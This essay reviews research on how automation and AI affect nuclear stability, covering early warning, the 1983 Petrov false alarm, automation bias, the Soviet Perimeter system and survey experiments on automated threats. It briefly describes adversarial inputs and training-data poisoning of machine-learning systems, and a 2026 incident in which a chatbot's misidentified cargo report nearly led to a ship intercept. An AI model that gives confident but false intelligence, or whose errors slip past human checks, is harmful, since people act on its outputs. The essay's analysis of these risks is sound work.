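# Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green on autonomy, AI and nuclear stability

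## The 2019 paper and its prediction about which states will automate

Nuclear-armed states have relied on automation for decades. Satellites and radars detect missile launches and alert officers, computers relay orders to the forces, and ballistic missiles steer themselves to their targets after launch. In the late 2010s, as machine learning improved and several countries began to overhaul their nuclear arsenals, researchers started to ask how much more states could automate before they made nuclear war more likely.

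Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) gave one of the fuller early accounts of how autonomy and AI could affect nuclear stability in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, a working paper posted in December 2019 on arXiv, where researchers share manuscripts before journal publication. All three have held posts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, but the paper is not a CNAS report. It examines early warning and command, the vehicles that carry nuclear weapons, and the conventional forces that would be fighting around them. Scharre told Field (2019), in *As the US, China, and Russia build new nuclear weapons systems*, that they wanted to understand the stabilizing effects of automation as well as the destabilizing ones. The paper reaches no verdict on the balance between the two, but it does predict which states will take the greater risks.

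In 2019 Michael Horowitz was a professor of political science at the University of Pennsylvania, Paul Scharre directed the technology and national security program at CNAS, and Alexander Velez-Green was a defense analyst in Washington. Of the three, Horowitz has done the most to develop the prediction. He was deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities from 2022 to 2024 and has since returned to the university. Scharre is now executive vice president of CNAS. Velez-Green has held senior policy posts at the Pentagon since January 2025 and was the principal drafter of the 2026 National Defense Strategy, according to the Department of War's biography, *Alexander Velez-Green*.

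### Stability and escalation

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A missile submarine hidden at sea, for instance, would survive the destruction of its home port. When two rivals both have this capability, and both know it, neither gains by striking first. Nuclear stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressure to strike first or to escalate to nuclear use. Two governments with submarines at sea, for example, can wait out an ambiguous alarm. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on emerging technologies, define the broader term "strategic stability" similarly, as a condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use.

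Besides rational incentives, events that nobody chose can also lead to war. In accidental escalation, a state commits a hostile act without meaning to, as when a faulty guidance system sends a missile into a neighbor's territory. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts deliberately but conveys a meaning it did not intend, as when a general orders the bombing of a communications site without knowing that the enemy also uses it to command nuclear forces. In catalytic escalation, a third party causes the escalation, as when a hacker takes over one country's drone and uses it to attack another country. Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that began by accident, though accidents have raised tensions between states many times.

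Nuclear command and control, the main setting for these dangers, is the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* divides it into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. Because the term covers everything from maintenance to the order to fire, readers learn very little from being told only that a country is "automating command and control".

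### Written rules and machine learning

Horowitz and colleagues mostly use "automated or autonomous system" to mean an older type of software, in which engineers write if-then rules and the machine follows them, sometimes under supervision and sometimes alone for a while. Airline autopilots work this way, and nuclear forces have long used such automation too. In 1968 the US Strategic Air Command brought into service a system for sending emergency orders to its forces. A person had to start it, but it could then transmit the message even if an attack destroyed the command centers. Machines that can only follow rules suit predictable work, but they often perform badly in situations their engineers did not foresee, and specialists call them brittle for this reason.

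In machine learning, engineers fit software to data instead of writing its rules by hand. To build a launch detector, they would train a neural network on many examples until it separated missile launches from other flashes of heat. The 2019 paper lists several weaknesses of the method. An adversary can craft an input that the network misidentifies with high confidence, and engineers at the time could reduce this vulnerability but not remove it. An adversary with access to the training data can poison it so that the system learns the wrong thing. Even without an adversary, a learning system may behave in ways its designers neither expected nor wanted. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green therefore judged machine learning too immature to run nuclear operations without human control, and they thought risk-averse bureaucracies unlikely to be among the first to adopt it there.

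The weaknesses of machine learning have persisted, while reluctance to use it in nuclear systems has weakened. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin describes some of the risks as inherent in machine learning. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, reports in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2026) that AI is being integrated into nuclear systems and that the safety frameworks to manage this do not yet exist. The 2019 paper's historical evidence comes almost entirely from rule-based machines, whereas the current debate, including Horowitz's own recent work, is about machine learning.

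The usual safeguard with either type is human oversight. A person "in the loop" must approve an action before the machine can take it, while a person "on the loop" watches and can intervene. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because people may trust a machine over their own judgment (automation bias) or refuse to rely on one that outperforms them (a trust gap).

### Always and never

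Governments also expect their nuclear forces always to be ready to launch when ordered and never to launch by accident or without authority, a demand that no airline faces. Horowitz and colleagues take this "always/never dilemma" from the political scientist Scott Sagan's 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. Sagan thought it effectively impossible to satisfy both requirements. A coded lock on a warhead makes a rogue launch harder, but it also adds something that can go wrong when a headquarters under attack sends a genuine order. Automation can help with either requirement. Software that authenticates orders helps prevent unauthorized launches, while software that moves launch authority down the chain of command when headquarters falls silent helps keep forces able to launch but makes a mistaken launch easier.

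Aviation regulators can judge a new autopilot by whether it lowers the number of crashes per million flights. Nuclear command has no comparable measure because there are no real nuclear exchanges to learn from. A single failure could be a catastrophe, and failing to fire also counts as a failure. Competition makes the problem worse because every precaution takes time or money or reduces readiness, and commanders weigh these drawbacks against an adversary who may be taking fewer precautions. "Safe enough" therefore has no agreed meaning, and two governments could accept the same estimate of a machine's error rate but disagree about using it because they fear different errors.

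### The prediction

A country's leaders may believe that a surprise attack could destroy most of their missiles, or kill the leaders themselves before they could give an order. A few more minutes of warning, a drone bomber that stays in the air for days, or a launch procedure with fewer steps might then decide whether they can retaliate at all. Automation offers this speed and endurance, but it also raises the risk of accident. These leaders may accept that added risk to reduce the one they already face, that their deterrent will fail.

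A government whose submarines would survive any attack can wait and retaliate later, so it gains less from faster warning. If its sensors miss a real attack (a false negative), it can still respond. Automation carries the same accident risk for this government as for an insecure state but brings little benefit, so the sensible course is to stay with people and older procedures. Horowitz and colleagues place the United States in this group. They expect insecure states to be more willing to automate early warning, deploy autonomous launch platforms, automate parts of target selection or adopt more automated launch postures, though not necessarily all of these together.

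The prediction depends on how secure a leader believes the country's second-strike capability to be, whatever the arsenal's true condition. Sullivan reports the claim in these terms in *NTI Seminar*, a summary of a talk by Horowitz. In March 2020 Horowitz presented the argument to an academic program of US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. In his slides, also titled *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz (2020) charted confidence in second-strike capability against interest in autonomous systems and named North Korea as a country that "in theory" should show greater interest. His reasons were its young arsenal, conventional inferiority, fear of decapitation (an attack that kills the leadership) and repressive regime.

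*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) makes almost the same prediction, that the more confident nuclear-armed states are in their second-strike capabilities, the less likely they are to integrate AI in ways that make escalation at machine speed more likely. North Korea "or even Pakistan" might be tempted to integrate it in those ways. Russian interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers would also fit the prediction, since Russia sees itself as weaker than the United States in conventional forces and may rely on its nuclear weapons earlier in a war.

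Horowitz now gives more weight to how trust in a technology changes over time. People tend to trust it too much at first, may later trust it too little, and with experience learn what to expect of it, so the same application could be dangerous in one decade and useful in another. He also stresses the speed of conventional war. In the Texas National Security Review interview *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), he describes a nuclear-armed state that fears even a conventionally armed opponent could decapitate it at machine speed. Such a state might adopt launch on warning or authorize subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons. He complains that most writing on the subject concerns the American arsenal, and says the country to worry about is North Korea.

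The prediction has the uncomfortable implication that a state may benefit when a rival's arsenal is better protected. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, suggest that modernizing nuclear forces to strengthen a second strike could reduce the incentive to automate. They also describe a motive unrelated to fear for one's own arsenal, which is that a state might automate its threats to coerce others. The second-strike argument does not account for this motive, which a secure state could also have.

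### Reasons to hold back, and a rival explanation

Horowitz himself makes the main counterargument. He writes that militaries "want their systems to work". They test equipment before they field it, and the difficulty of validating AI for critical tasks already hinders its adoption in the American military. Leaders also dislike giving up control. Here he draws on the political scientist Dan Reiter, whose *Untied Hands* (2025) argues that leaders in a crisis keep ways out for themselves. Handing the launch decision to a machine would remove the last of these. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* makes a similar case but concedes one historical exception, Perimeter, the Soviet system for ensuring retaliation after a decapitating strike.

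The point about control is the stronger of the two. Whether a nuclear system "works" depends on which half of the always/never dilemma a government fears more, and leaders who expect a decapitation strike would consider a force that doesn't launch after their deaths to have failed. Secure and insecure leaders both want control, which should reduce risky automation everywhere but leaves open whether insecure states do more of it than others.

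Horowitz also offers a rival explanation, which he treats as independent of second-strike confidence. Autocrats distrust their populations and often their soldiers. Many organize their armed forces to prevent coups, even when this makes those forces somewhat less effective in combat. An autocrat may fear that officers secretly opposed to the regime would disobey a launch order, and automation can reduce the number of people who could refuse. Democracies have less reason to reduce that number.

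The two explanations are hard to separate, because North Korea, Horowitz's best example, is both insecure and autocratic. But they predict different kinds of automation. A ruler who distrusts his officers wants equipment that carries out his order without them, while one who expects to be killed wants a system that can act without him, which may require trusting his officers more. Perimeter, which by most accounts would have passed launch authority to officers on duty, fits the fear of decapitation better than the fear of disloyalty.

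### What would count against it

Horowitz calls the prediction an empirical question and says that the evidence does not yet support even a weak claim about AI's effect on stability. The United States, Britain, France and China have all said that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. China's statement is a little surprising, because Horowitz says in the Texas National Security Review interview that Chinese leaders have worried for decades about an American decapitating strike. He takes the statements as a sign that the wish for control has so far prevailed. But they do not settle much, because outsiders cannot verify them and a state could keep such a promise while adopting launch on warning.

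The clearest evidence against the prediction would be a secure state taking a dangerous step, such as Washington letting software order a launch, or removing the officers who check warnings, while it still trusted its submarines. More automation alone would not be enough, because the prediction concerns risky uses. American early warning is already semi-automated, as Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, and the modernization of the command system is making the question of whether to add AI more urgent. Anyone who wants to test the prediction has to decide in advance which uses are risky, and has to measure a state's confidence by something other than how much it wants to automate, because otherwise almost any outcome will fit.

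China may offer the best test, because its arsenal is changing while its type of regime is not. Schwartz and Horowitz expect the arsenal to grow from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. If that growth makes Chinese leaders more confident, their interest in risky automation should decline. If their interest grew instead, that would count against the prediction, unless improved American forces had cancelled the gain in confidence. Lasting restraint on automation in North Korea would also count against it, but outsiders might never learn of it. Horowitz says he has no idea what North Korea thinks about the subject.

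He also raises the possibility that only the United States has a reliable second strike, with Britain and France as uncertain cases. The comparison between secure and insecure states would then rest largely on one country, which differs from the others in many respects besides its confidence. He adds that the whole argument could mislead, because militaries may add AI in many small places, and these good but imperfect components may interact in ways that nobody tracks. A secure state could also suffer an accident caused by such interactions, since it would not require any leader to gamble.

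## Early warning, the Petrov case and automation bias

Nuclear early warning depends heavily on automation because a missile fired from another continent arrives in about half an hour. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines. A computer on the ground checks each signal against rules for what a launch looks like and raises an alarm if it matches. A watch officer judges the alarm and reports to a higher headquarters, where staff compare it with other sensors, mainly radars that detect missiles once they rise above the horizon. The headquarters then alerts the leaders who can order a response. Errors can enter at any step, and people near the end of the chain often see only a conclusion, without the data behind it.

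### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that received signals from Oko, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. Tensions were high that autumn because Soviet forces had recently shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and the United States was openly planning to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000).

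Petrov described the night thirty years later in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A siren howled and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A minute later the siren sounded for a second missile, then for a third, fourth and fifth, and the wording changed from "launch" to "missile strike". Petrov's job was to report an attack to his superiors, but he called the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. When nothing had exploded after 23 minutes, he knew he had been right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the satellite's sensors.

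According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, Petrov doubted the alert because he found it odd that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he did not entirely trust the new system, and ground radars had still not confirmed the launches minutes later. He told the BBC that the strength of the alert also bothered him. The target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he was not sure that this was possible under the circumstances. He was still not certain. His well-known estimate of 50-50 odds dates from 2013, and there is no sign that he wrote down any such figure on the night.

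Petrov's best reason for doubting the alarm was that ground radars had detected no missiles, because the radars were independent of the satellites that raised it. His argument that a real attack would involve more than five missiles rested on an assumption about American war plans, and it would have misled him if the United States had chosen to begin with a small strike.

Horowitz probably overstates the danger when he writes that nuclear war "could have easily resulted" if Petrov had trusted the machine. His claim is close to the popular version of the story, in which a report of an attack would have led to Soviet retaliation. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a skeptical account from the Russian think tank PIR Center, draws on correspondence with Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant general. By this account, Petrov's duty was only to pass the alarm to the main warning center,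 whose staff would have checked it against other sensors before informing the supreme commander and the defense minister. Lata adds that the satellites were still being tested and that the military had not yet connected them to the control loop.

Soviet doctrine is a further reason for doubt. In 1983 the Soviet Union planned to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate with its surviving forces, and it had only begun to prepare for launching while under attack. If every headquarters had believed the alarm, the leadership might have issued a preliminary command that readied the forces to retaliate, but it would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching. The more realistic danger was that American intelligence would notice Soviet forces raising their readiness in a tense month for no visible reason.

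PIR Center has its own slant. It dismisses the Western coverage as propaganda and relies on one general's memory. But it points out that Petrov's story changed between interviews, including on whether the operators watching the monitors had helped him decide.

The Petrov case shows that rule-based software with more than two dozen checks can report an imaginary attack at its highest level of confidence. It is much weaker evidence of how often officers would resist such a report, since the case became famous because one officer did and was right. Petrov, who had a civilian education, thought his military-educated colleagues would have raised the alarm, in which case the outcome depended on who was on duty.

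Staff caught other false alarms by following procedure. Forden and colleagues describe how, on 9 November 1979, American missile crews received warning of a massive Soviet strike and strapped themselves into their chairs. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes another American case, in which a committee checked the raw sensor data and found that nobody had launched any missiles. A single faulty computer chip had made the displays show random numbers of missiles.

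### How much an alarm should count

A worked example shows why even a good sensor should not settle the matter. The example is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from the 2019 paper. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack during any one watch is 1 in 100,000. The sensor detects 99% of attacks, and it gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 watches without an attack. When it sounds, the probability that an attack is under way is

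(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%.

In ten million watches, the sensor would detect 99 of the 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Attacks are so rare that almost every alarm an officer hears would be false.

A second sensor with the same error rates, but whose errors are independent of the first's, would confirm 98 of the 99 detected attacks but only 10 of the 10,000 false alarms. When both sensors report an attack, the probability of a real one therefore rises to about 91%. If the second sensor should have detected the missiles but reports nothing, the probability falls to about 0.01%.

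The 91% chance of attack when both sensors give a warning depends on the sensors being independent. Podvig (1994) explains that satellites and radars form two layers that work on different physical principles, so one natural phenomenon is unlikely to fool both. The Soviet Union never completed its radar network and could not follow this principle strictly. If the two sensors shared a weakness, and the second repeated half of the first's false alarms, the chance of attack when both gave a warning would be only about 2%. Officers unaware of the weakness might still believe it was 91%.

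The starting estimate matters just as much. An officer who puts the chance of an attack tonight at 1 in 1,000 should conclude from the first alarm alone that the odds are about even. Petrov's 50-50 estimate would then have been reasonable for someone who thought that autumn unusually dangerous and had not yet taken the radars into account. In a crisis, leaders have reason to take an alarm more seriously even though the equipment is no more accurate than before.

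### Trusting the machine too much

This arithmetic helps officers only if they weigh an alarm correctly, and automation bias makes that less likely. In the main experiment Horowitz cites, reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people carry out a simulated flight task. Some had the help of a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and others did not. The computer was very reliable but not perfect.

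The participants without the computer did better at monitoring. Those who had it missed events that it failed to point out, which the psychologists call errors of omission. They also committed errors of commission, following the computer's advice even when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were always correct. A watch officer who passed on a false alarm even though radars detected nothing would commit an error of commission. An officer who stopped looking at the data because the screen showed no warning could miss an attack, which would be an error of omission.

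Because the experiment compared people with and without the aid, it is better evidence of cause than any accident report. However, the result may not carry over to nuclear warning. A flight simulator presents one event after another, whereas a watch officer may serve for years without a serious alarm. Nobody in a simulator fears that a mistake could start a war, and that fear could make officers more careful or more inclined to shift responsibility to the computer.

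The main military example of automation bias comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when crews of the American Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft. Human operators had the final decision to fire in both cases, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Horowitz and colleagues report that Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" throughout the Patriot community. They also quote Army researchers who concluded that operators had in effect ceded control to the machine. Their main source is John Hawley, whose studies of the Patriot include the CNAS report *Patriot Wars* (2017). Patriot crews now train on such scenarios.

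The Patriot crews were fully "in the loop", so the case is strong evidence against treating human approval as a sufficient safeguard. But investigators named automation bias as one of several factors, and it is rarely possible to separate the factors in an accident. The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 shows how loosely people can apply the label. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues cited it as an example of pilots who did not understand how their automation would respond, while in 2026 Horowitz cited it as an example of pilots who trusted the automation over their own judgment. These are different failures, and training against one might do little to prevent the other.

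Research on chatbots has had similar results to the flight simulator study. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes a finding by Wharton researchers that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on them even when they know the results are wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender".

A chatbot was also involved in a recent American near miss, which Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. According to the summary by Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst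 at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

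CNN's account rests on four unnamed sources, and the episode it describes only partly fits the definition of automation bias, because the analyst may have had no contrary evidence to ignore and may simply not have checked. The episode shows more clearly how a familiar format can give a weak conclusion authority as it moves up the chain. The officials who caught the error had time to go back to the source material, but the recipients of a missile warning might not.

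### Trusting it too little

Horowitz and colleagues call the opposite error the trust gap. They cite experiments in which Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between a human forecaster and an algorithm. People preferred the human even after watching the algorithm do better, and they lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person after seeing a mistake. The military evidence is weaker. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald surveyed the controllers who call in air strikes for ground troops and found that they tended to prefer crewed aircraft to drones, but other military personnel dispute that this reflects practice.

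In early warning, this trust gap could lead officers to dismiss a correct alarm because they have seen too many false ones. A government might also keep an old warning system when a better one is available, and so get more false alarms than necessary.

Horowitz tries to reconcile the two errors with a three-stage model of how trust changes: automation bias, trust gap and calibration. The trust gap opens when disappointment or accidents lower people's confidence while the technology keeps improving. He thinks automation bias is the most dangerous stage for strategic stability, and suggests a small trust gap might even be useful in missile warning as a hedge against it.

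Horowitz bases his claim about the role of experience on an experiment that he and Lauren Kahn ran in several countries and reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They found that people with a little knowledge of AI were overconfident in it and more prone to automation bias. This pattern is a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. Greater knowledge reduced the bias. This supports training for watch officers, and it means that an organization's staff can learn to use a technology well without waiting for it to mature.

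However, the study compares people who know more with people who know less, while the model describes how a whole community changes over time. Horowitz calls the model notional and accepts that some technologies skip the early excitement and that accidents can set adoption back. Nuclear warning officers also have less chance to learn how far to trust their system than drivers using a navigation app, who find out within the hour whether it was right. The officers can learn from false alarms, but they have no real attacks from which to learn what the system misses. A new version of the software may also fail in new ways, so some of their experience no longer applies.

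### What the officer sees

Training is one remedy, and Horowitz and colleagues suggest another, which is to change what the display shows. Oko's sensors had measured a flash of light. "Launch" was an inference from that flash, and "missile strike" was a further inference. A screen that displayed "flash" would have shown Petrov what the system had measured and left the interpretation to him. The drawback is that the officer has to take an extra step, which would use up time in a real attack.

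The American false alarm with the faulty chip supports the idea, since the raw data were correct but the displays were wrong. It does not show that more cautious wording would change what a frightened officer does. An officer who has learned that "flash" nearly always means "launch" will soon read one as the other. Access to the measurements and to the state of the other sensors probably matters more than wording.

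### Programs that estimate intentions

Oko was built to detect launches. The Soviet leadership also wanted to know whether the United States was preparing to attack, and it told the KGB to build a computer program for this, called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The program tracked the balance of forces between the two countries and was supposed to notify Soviet leaders when they would need to strike first to prevent the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Fischer, in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study for the CIA, describes the accompanying intelligence collection effort, which began in 1981 under the name RYAN.

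Soviet leaders already feared that the United States was seeking the ability to win with a first strike. Intelligence officers tended to send reports that agreed with this view, the program turned them into assessments that appeared to confirm it, and the leaders' fears grew. Many of the leaders had trained as engineers, which Horowitz and colleagues think may have made them more inclined to believe a quantitative result. In November 1983, during the NATO command exercise Able Archer 83, Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some forces because it feared that the exercise was cover for an attack.

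The program's separate effect is hard to establish, because the leaders were afraid before it existed and a slanted set of paper files could also have misled them. But such a program can do harm without ever producing a false alarm. If it persuades leaders that the chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 rather than the true 1 in 100,000, then in the earlier illustration they will read a satellite alarm as an even chance of war when the real chance is 1%. They would make this mistake even if the watch officers did their jobs perfectly.

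Citing the researcher Lora Saalman, Horowitz and colleagues write that Chinese officials worry most about false negatives, because they doubt that their warning systems would detect a sudden attack that leaves few traces. American officials worry more about false positives. China has invested heavily in AI for decision support partly because it fears missing an attack, which is consistent with the prediction that insecure states accept more risk. Engineers can usually make a detector miss less by making it more sensitive, but it will then give more false alarms. If the sensor in the illustration caught 99.9% of attacks but gave a false alarm in 1 of every 100 watches, the chance of an attack after an alarm would be only about 0.1%. Chinese officers would then need to be more skeptical of each alarm than American officers, even though their leaders are more afraid of missing an attack. The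 2019 paper also suggests that Chinese officials may be prone to automation bias, but it infers this from their public enthusiasm for AI, which is weak evidence of how officers behave on duty.

### Better software and the missing attacks

Better automation could reduce these dangers. If new software lowered the false alarm rate in the illustration from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 without missing more attacks, it would eliminate nine out of ten false alarms. But about 91% of alarms would still be false, and officers who seldom heard an alarm might find it harder to doubt one.

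Horowitz also expects faster recognition of launches to give leaders more time and a better chance to think slowly instead of reacting on instinct. In Petrov's case, detection was already quick, with alerts arriving about a minute apart, but he lacked confirmation. Software that combined satellite and radar data sooner would have helped him more than faster alerts.

The largest obstacle to using machine learning for early warning is the lack of real attacks to learn from. No country has recorded a large nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train a warning system partly on simulated ones, which Horowitz says makes a flaw or an accident more likely. A simulation relies on its designers' guesses about how an attack would look, and an adversary who wanted surprise would try to attack in a way they hadn't guessed.

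Today's models are far more capable than those of 2019, and they can learn a new task from fewer examples and combine many types of data. This should help them recognize launches, because missile tests and space launches supply real examples, but they still have no real attacks to learn from. Engineers can use data from decades of peace to measure how often a system raises false alarms, but they can't measure what share of real attacks it would miss. A government could therefore check the illustration's 99% detection rate only against tests and simulations.

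Judging intentions is even harder. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a state preparing to strike first may look much like one preparing to respond to an attack it believes is coming, and that its leaders may not yet have decided anything. A stronger model could detect more unusual activity and suggest more explanations for it, including innocent ones that a tired analyst would overlook, but it could not find evidence of a decision that nobody had made.

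A government might nevertheless come to trust such a system completely. Horowitz warns that the government might then employ fewer watch officers or remove them from the process, leaving nobody in Petrov's position at the next false alarm.

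## Launch decisions, dead hand systems and human control

Even perfect early warning would not help a government if an attack killed everyone who could order retaliation. A dead hand system is a way to ensure retaliation after the leaders are dead. The Soviet Union reportedly created one in the 1980s, called Perimeter, and people still refer to it when they debate automating launch decisions.

### How Perimeter worked

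Horowitz and colleagues reconstruct Perimeter largely from interviews with former Soviet officers. Once Moscow activated the system in a crisis, a network of light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors would monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If they detected one, the system would check for contact with the General Staff, the headquarters of the armed forces. If no order to halt arrived within a set period, between about 15 minutes and an hour, the system would transfer launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker. The officers would launch communication rockets to fly over the country and transmit launch codes to missiles in hardened silos.

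A person therefore remained in the loop, but the system bypassed the normal chain of command. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), Michael Depp and Scharre, his colleague at CNAS, describe the officer who would receive launch authority as relatively junior. This officer would probably find it harder to doubt the machine than Petrov did. Petrov could telephone army headquarters, whereas Perimeter would transfer authority only when headquarters had gone silent.

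Former Soviet officials disagree about whether Perimeter ever entered service. Andrian Danilevich and Viktor Surikov said that the Soviet Union investigated and possibly developed a dead hand but never deployed one, though they may have meant a fully automatic version. Vitalii Kataev and Varfolomei Korobushin said that the system was active but left unclear how much of it was automatic. Depp and Scharre add that senior Russian officials called it "combat ready" in 2011 and "improved" in 2018. Those statements make it likely that some version exists, although Russia also has an interest in having its enemies think so.

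The accounts also differ on details that matter for safety. In the 2019 paper, the duty officers launch the rockets, but in Horowitz's 2026 article, the system fires them itself after transferring authority to local commanders. If the second version is right, the officers in the bunker could not have stopped the order from going out. In the 2019 paper, the system also waits for an order to halt, while Schwartz and Horowitz describe it as testing for a working communications link. If the system waits for an order, people at headquarters who were alive but too confused to send one would lose control of the decision.

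### Why the Soviet Union kept it secret

According to former Soviet officers, the Perimeter dead hand was meant to influence Soviet leaders. It could therefore be useful even when kept secret, although a secret threat cannot deter an adversary. A leader who receives an unclear warning of a surprise attack may feel he has to "use or lose" his missiles within minutes. If he knows his forces will retaliate even after his death, he can wait to see whether anything explodes. This patience could have been valuable in a false alarm like that of 1983.

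The explanation is plausible, but it relies on former officers' accounts, and Horowitz and colleagues cite no crisis in which a Soviet leader waited because of Perimeter. The system also created a risk of transferring launch authority by mistake. This could happen only if Perimeter was active, registered a nuclear explosion and lost contact with headquarters. These conditions would rarely coincide in peacetime but could easily do so in a crisis, because Moscow would already have switched the system on and a single explosion near the capital could also cut communications.

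Perimeter's secrecy was also a risk, because American planners who did not know about the system could have overestimated what a strike on the Soviet leadership would achieve. Horowitz and colleagues argue more broadly that states view automation differently, so a government may misjudge the risks its adversary is willing to run.

### Ten-second retargeting

Automation also made it easier for both countries to stop aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime, a precaution they took after the Cold War. Computers could reportedly restore the wartime targets of either country's entire missile arsenal in ten seconds. Horowitz and colleagues have no doubt that this speed helped make the leaders comfortable with the change.

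The safety benefit of the precaution depends on where a missile would go after an accidental launch. American missiles were reportedly aimed at the middle of the ocean. Russian missiles reportedly reverted to their wartime targets in the United States if they took off without a flight plan, so the precaution gave no protection in the case where it should have helped most. If a leader deliberately ordered a launch because of a false alarm, neither country's arrangement would delay it by more than ten seconds.

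In a crisis, faster procedures give leaders more of the available half hour to decide. But removing any step also removes a chance for somebody to notice a mistake.

### Threats that tie a leader's hands

A government could also automate retaliation openly, to make a threat believable. If a nuclear-armed state threatens another that can strike back, carrying out the threat would be suicidal, so the target may assume it is a bluff. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out the window wins, because the other driver knows he must now swerve to prevent a crash. A computer that launches automatically would serve the same purpose, because it would carry out the threat without giving leaders a chance to reconsider.

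Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green object that a state could not easily show an adversary what its software would do. It would be like tearing out the steering wheel but being unable to throw it out of the window. The state would give up its own flexibility without convincing the adversary, which would make the crisis less stable.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that the target of a threat will back down if it puts the chance of a nuclear attack above 50%. It thinks the chance would be 40% if a human leader had to decide and 60% if a machine did. With proof of the machine, it backs down. If it sees only a one-in-four chance that the machine exists, its estimate is

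0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 40% = 45%,

and it goes ahead. If the machine is real after all, the target has accepted a 60% risk that it would have refused had it known.

The 2019 paper allows for a vaguer use of automation that requires less proof. A weaker state could leave its adversary unsure what would trigger a launch and hope that this uncertainty limits the scale of any attack.

### The survey experiments

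In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Horowitz tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more persuasive. They ran three survey experiments in Britain, two with members of the public and one with Members of Parliament (MPs). In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Participants first read that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO, without an explicit nuclear threat, not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read a version in which he threatened to respond by launching at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries.

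In one version of this explicit threat, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected that NATO had crossed the line. Members of the public read one version, while MPs read both in random order. The table shows the effect of adding automation to the explicit threat.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
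|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower | No significant difference | Lower, by about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

Making the threat explicit had more consistent effects than automating it. In the first experiment, the share of participants who thought a nuclear attack more likely than not rose from 35% after the vague warning to 56% after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. Explicit threats also worked on MPs, though more weakly. They had a drawback for Russia, because members of the public saw it as more threatening and became more supportive of military spending.

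The results for automation are not very consistent. In theory, an automated threat works because the target thinks an attack is more likely and therefore backs down. The first experiment found both effects. In the second, participants thought an attack was more likely but were not significantly less willing to cross the line. The MPs were less willing to cross it, although they thought an attack was hardly more likely (39.1% against 38.5%).

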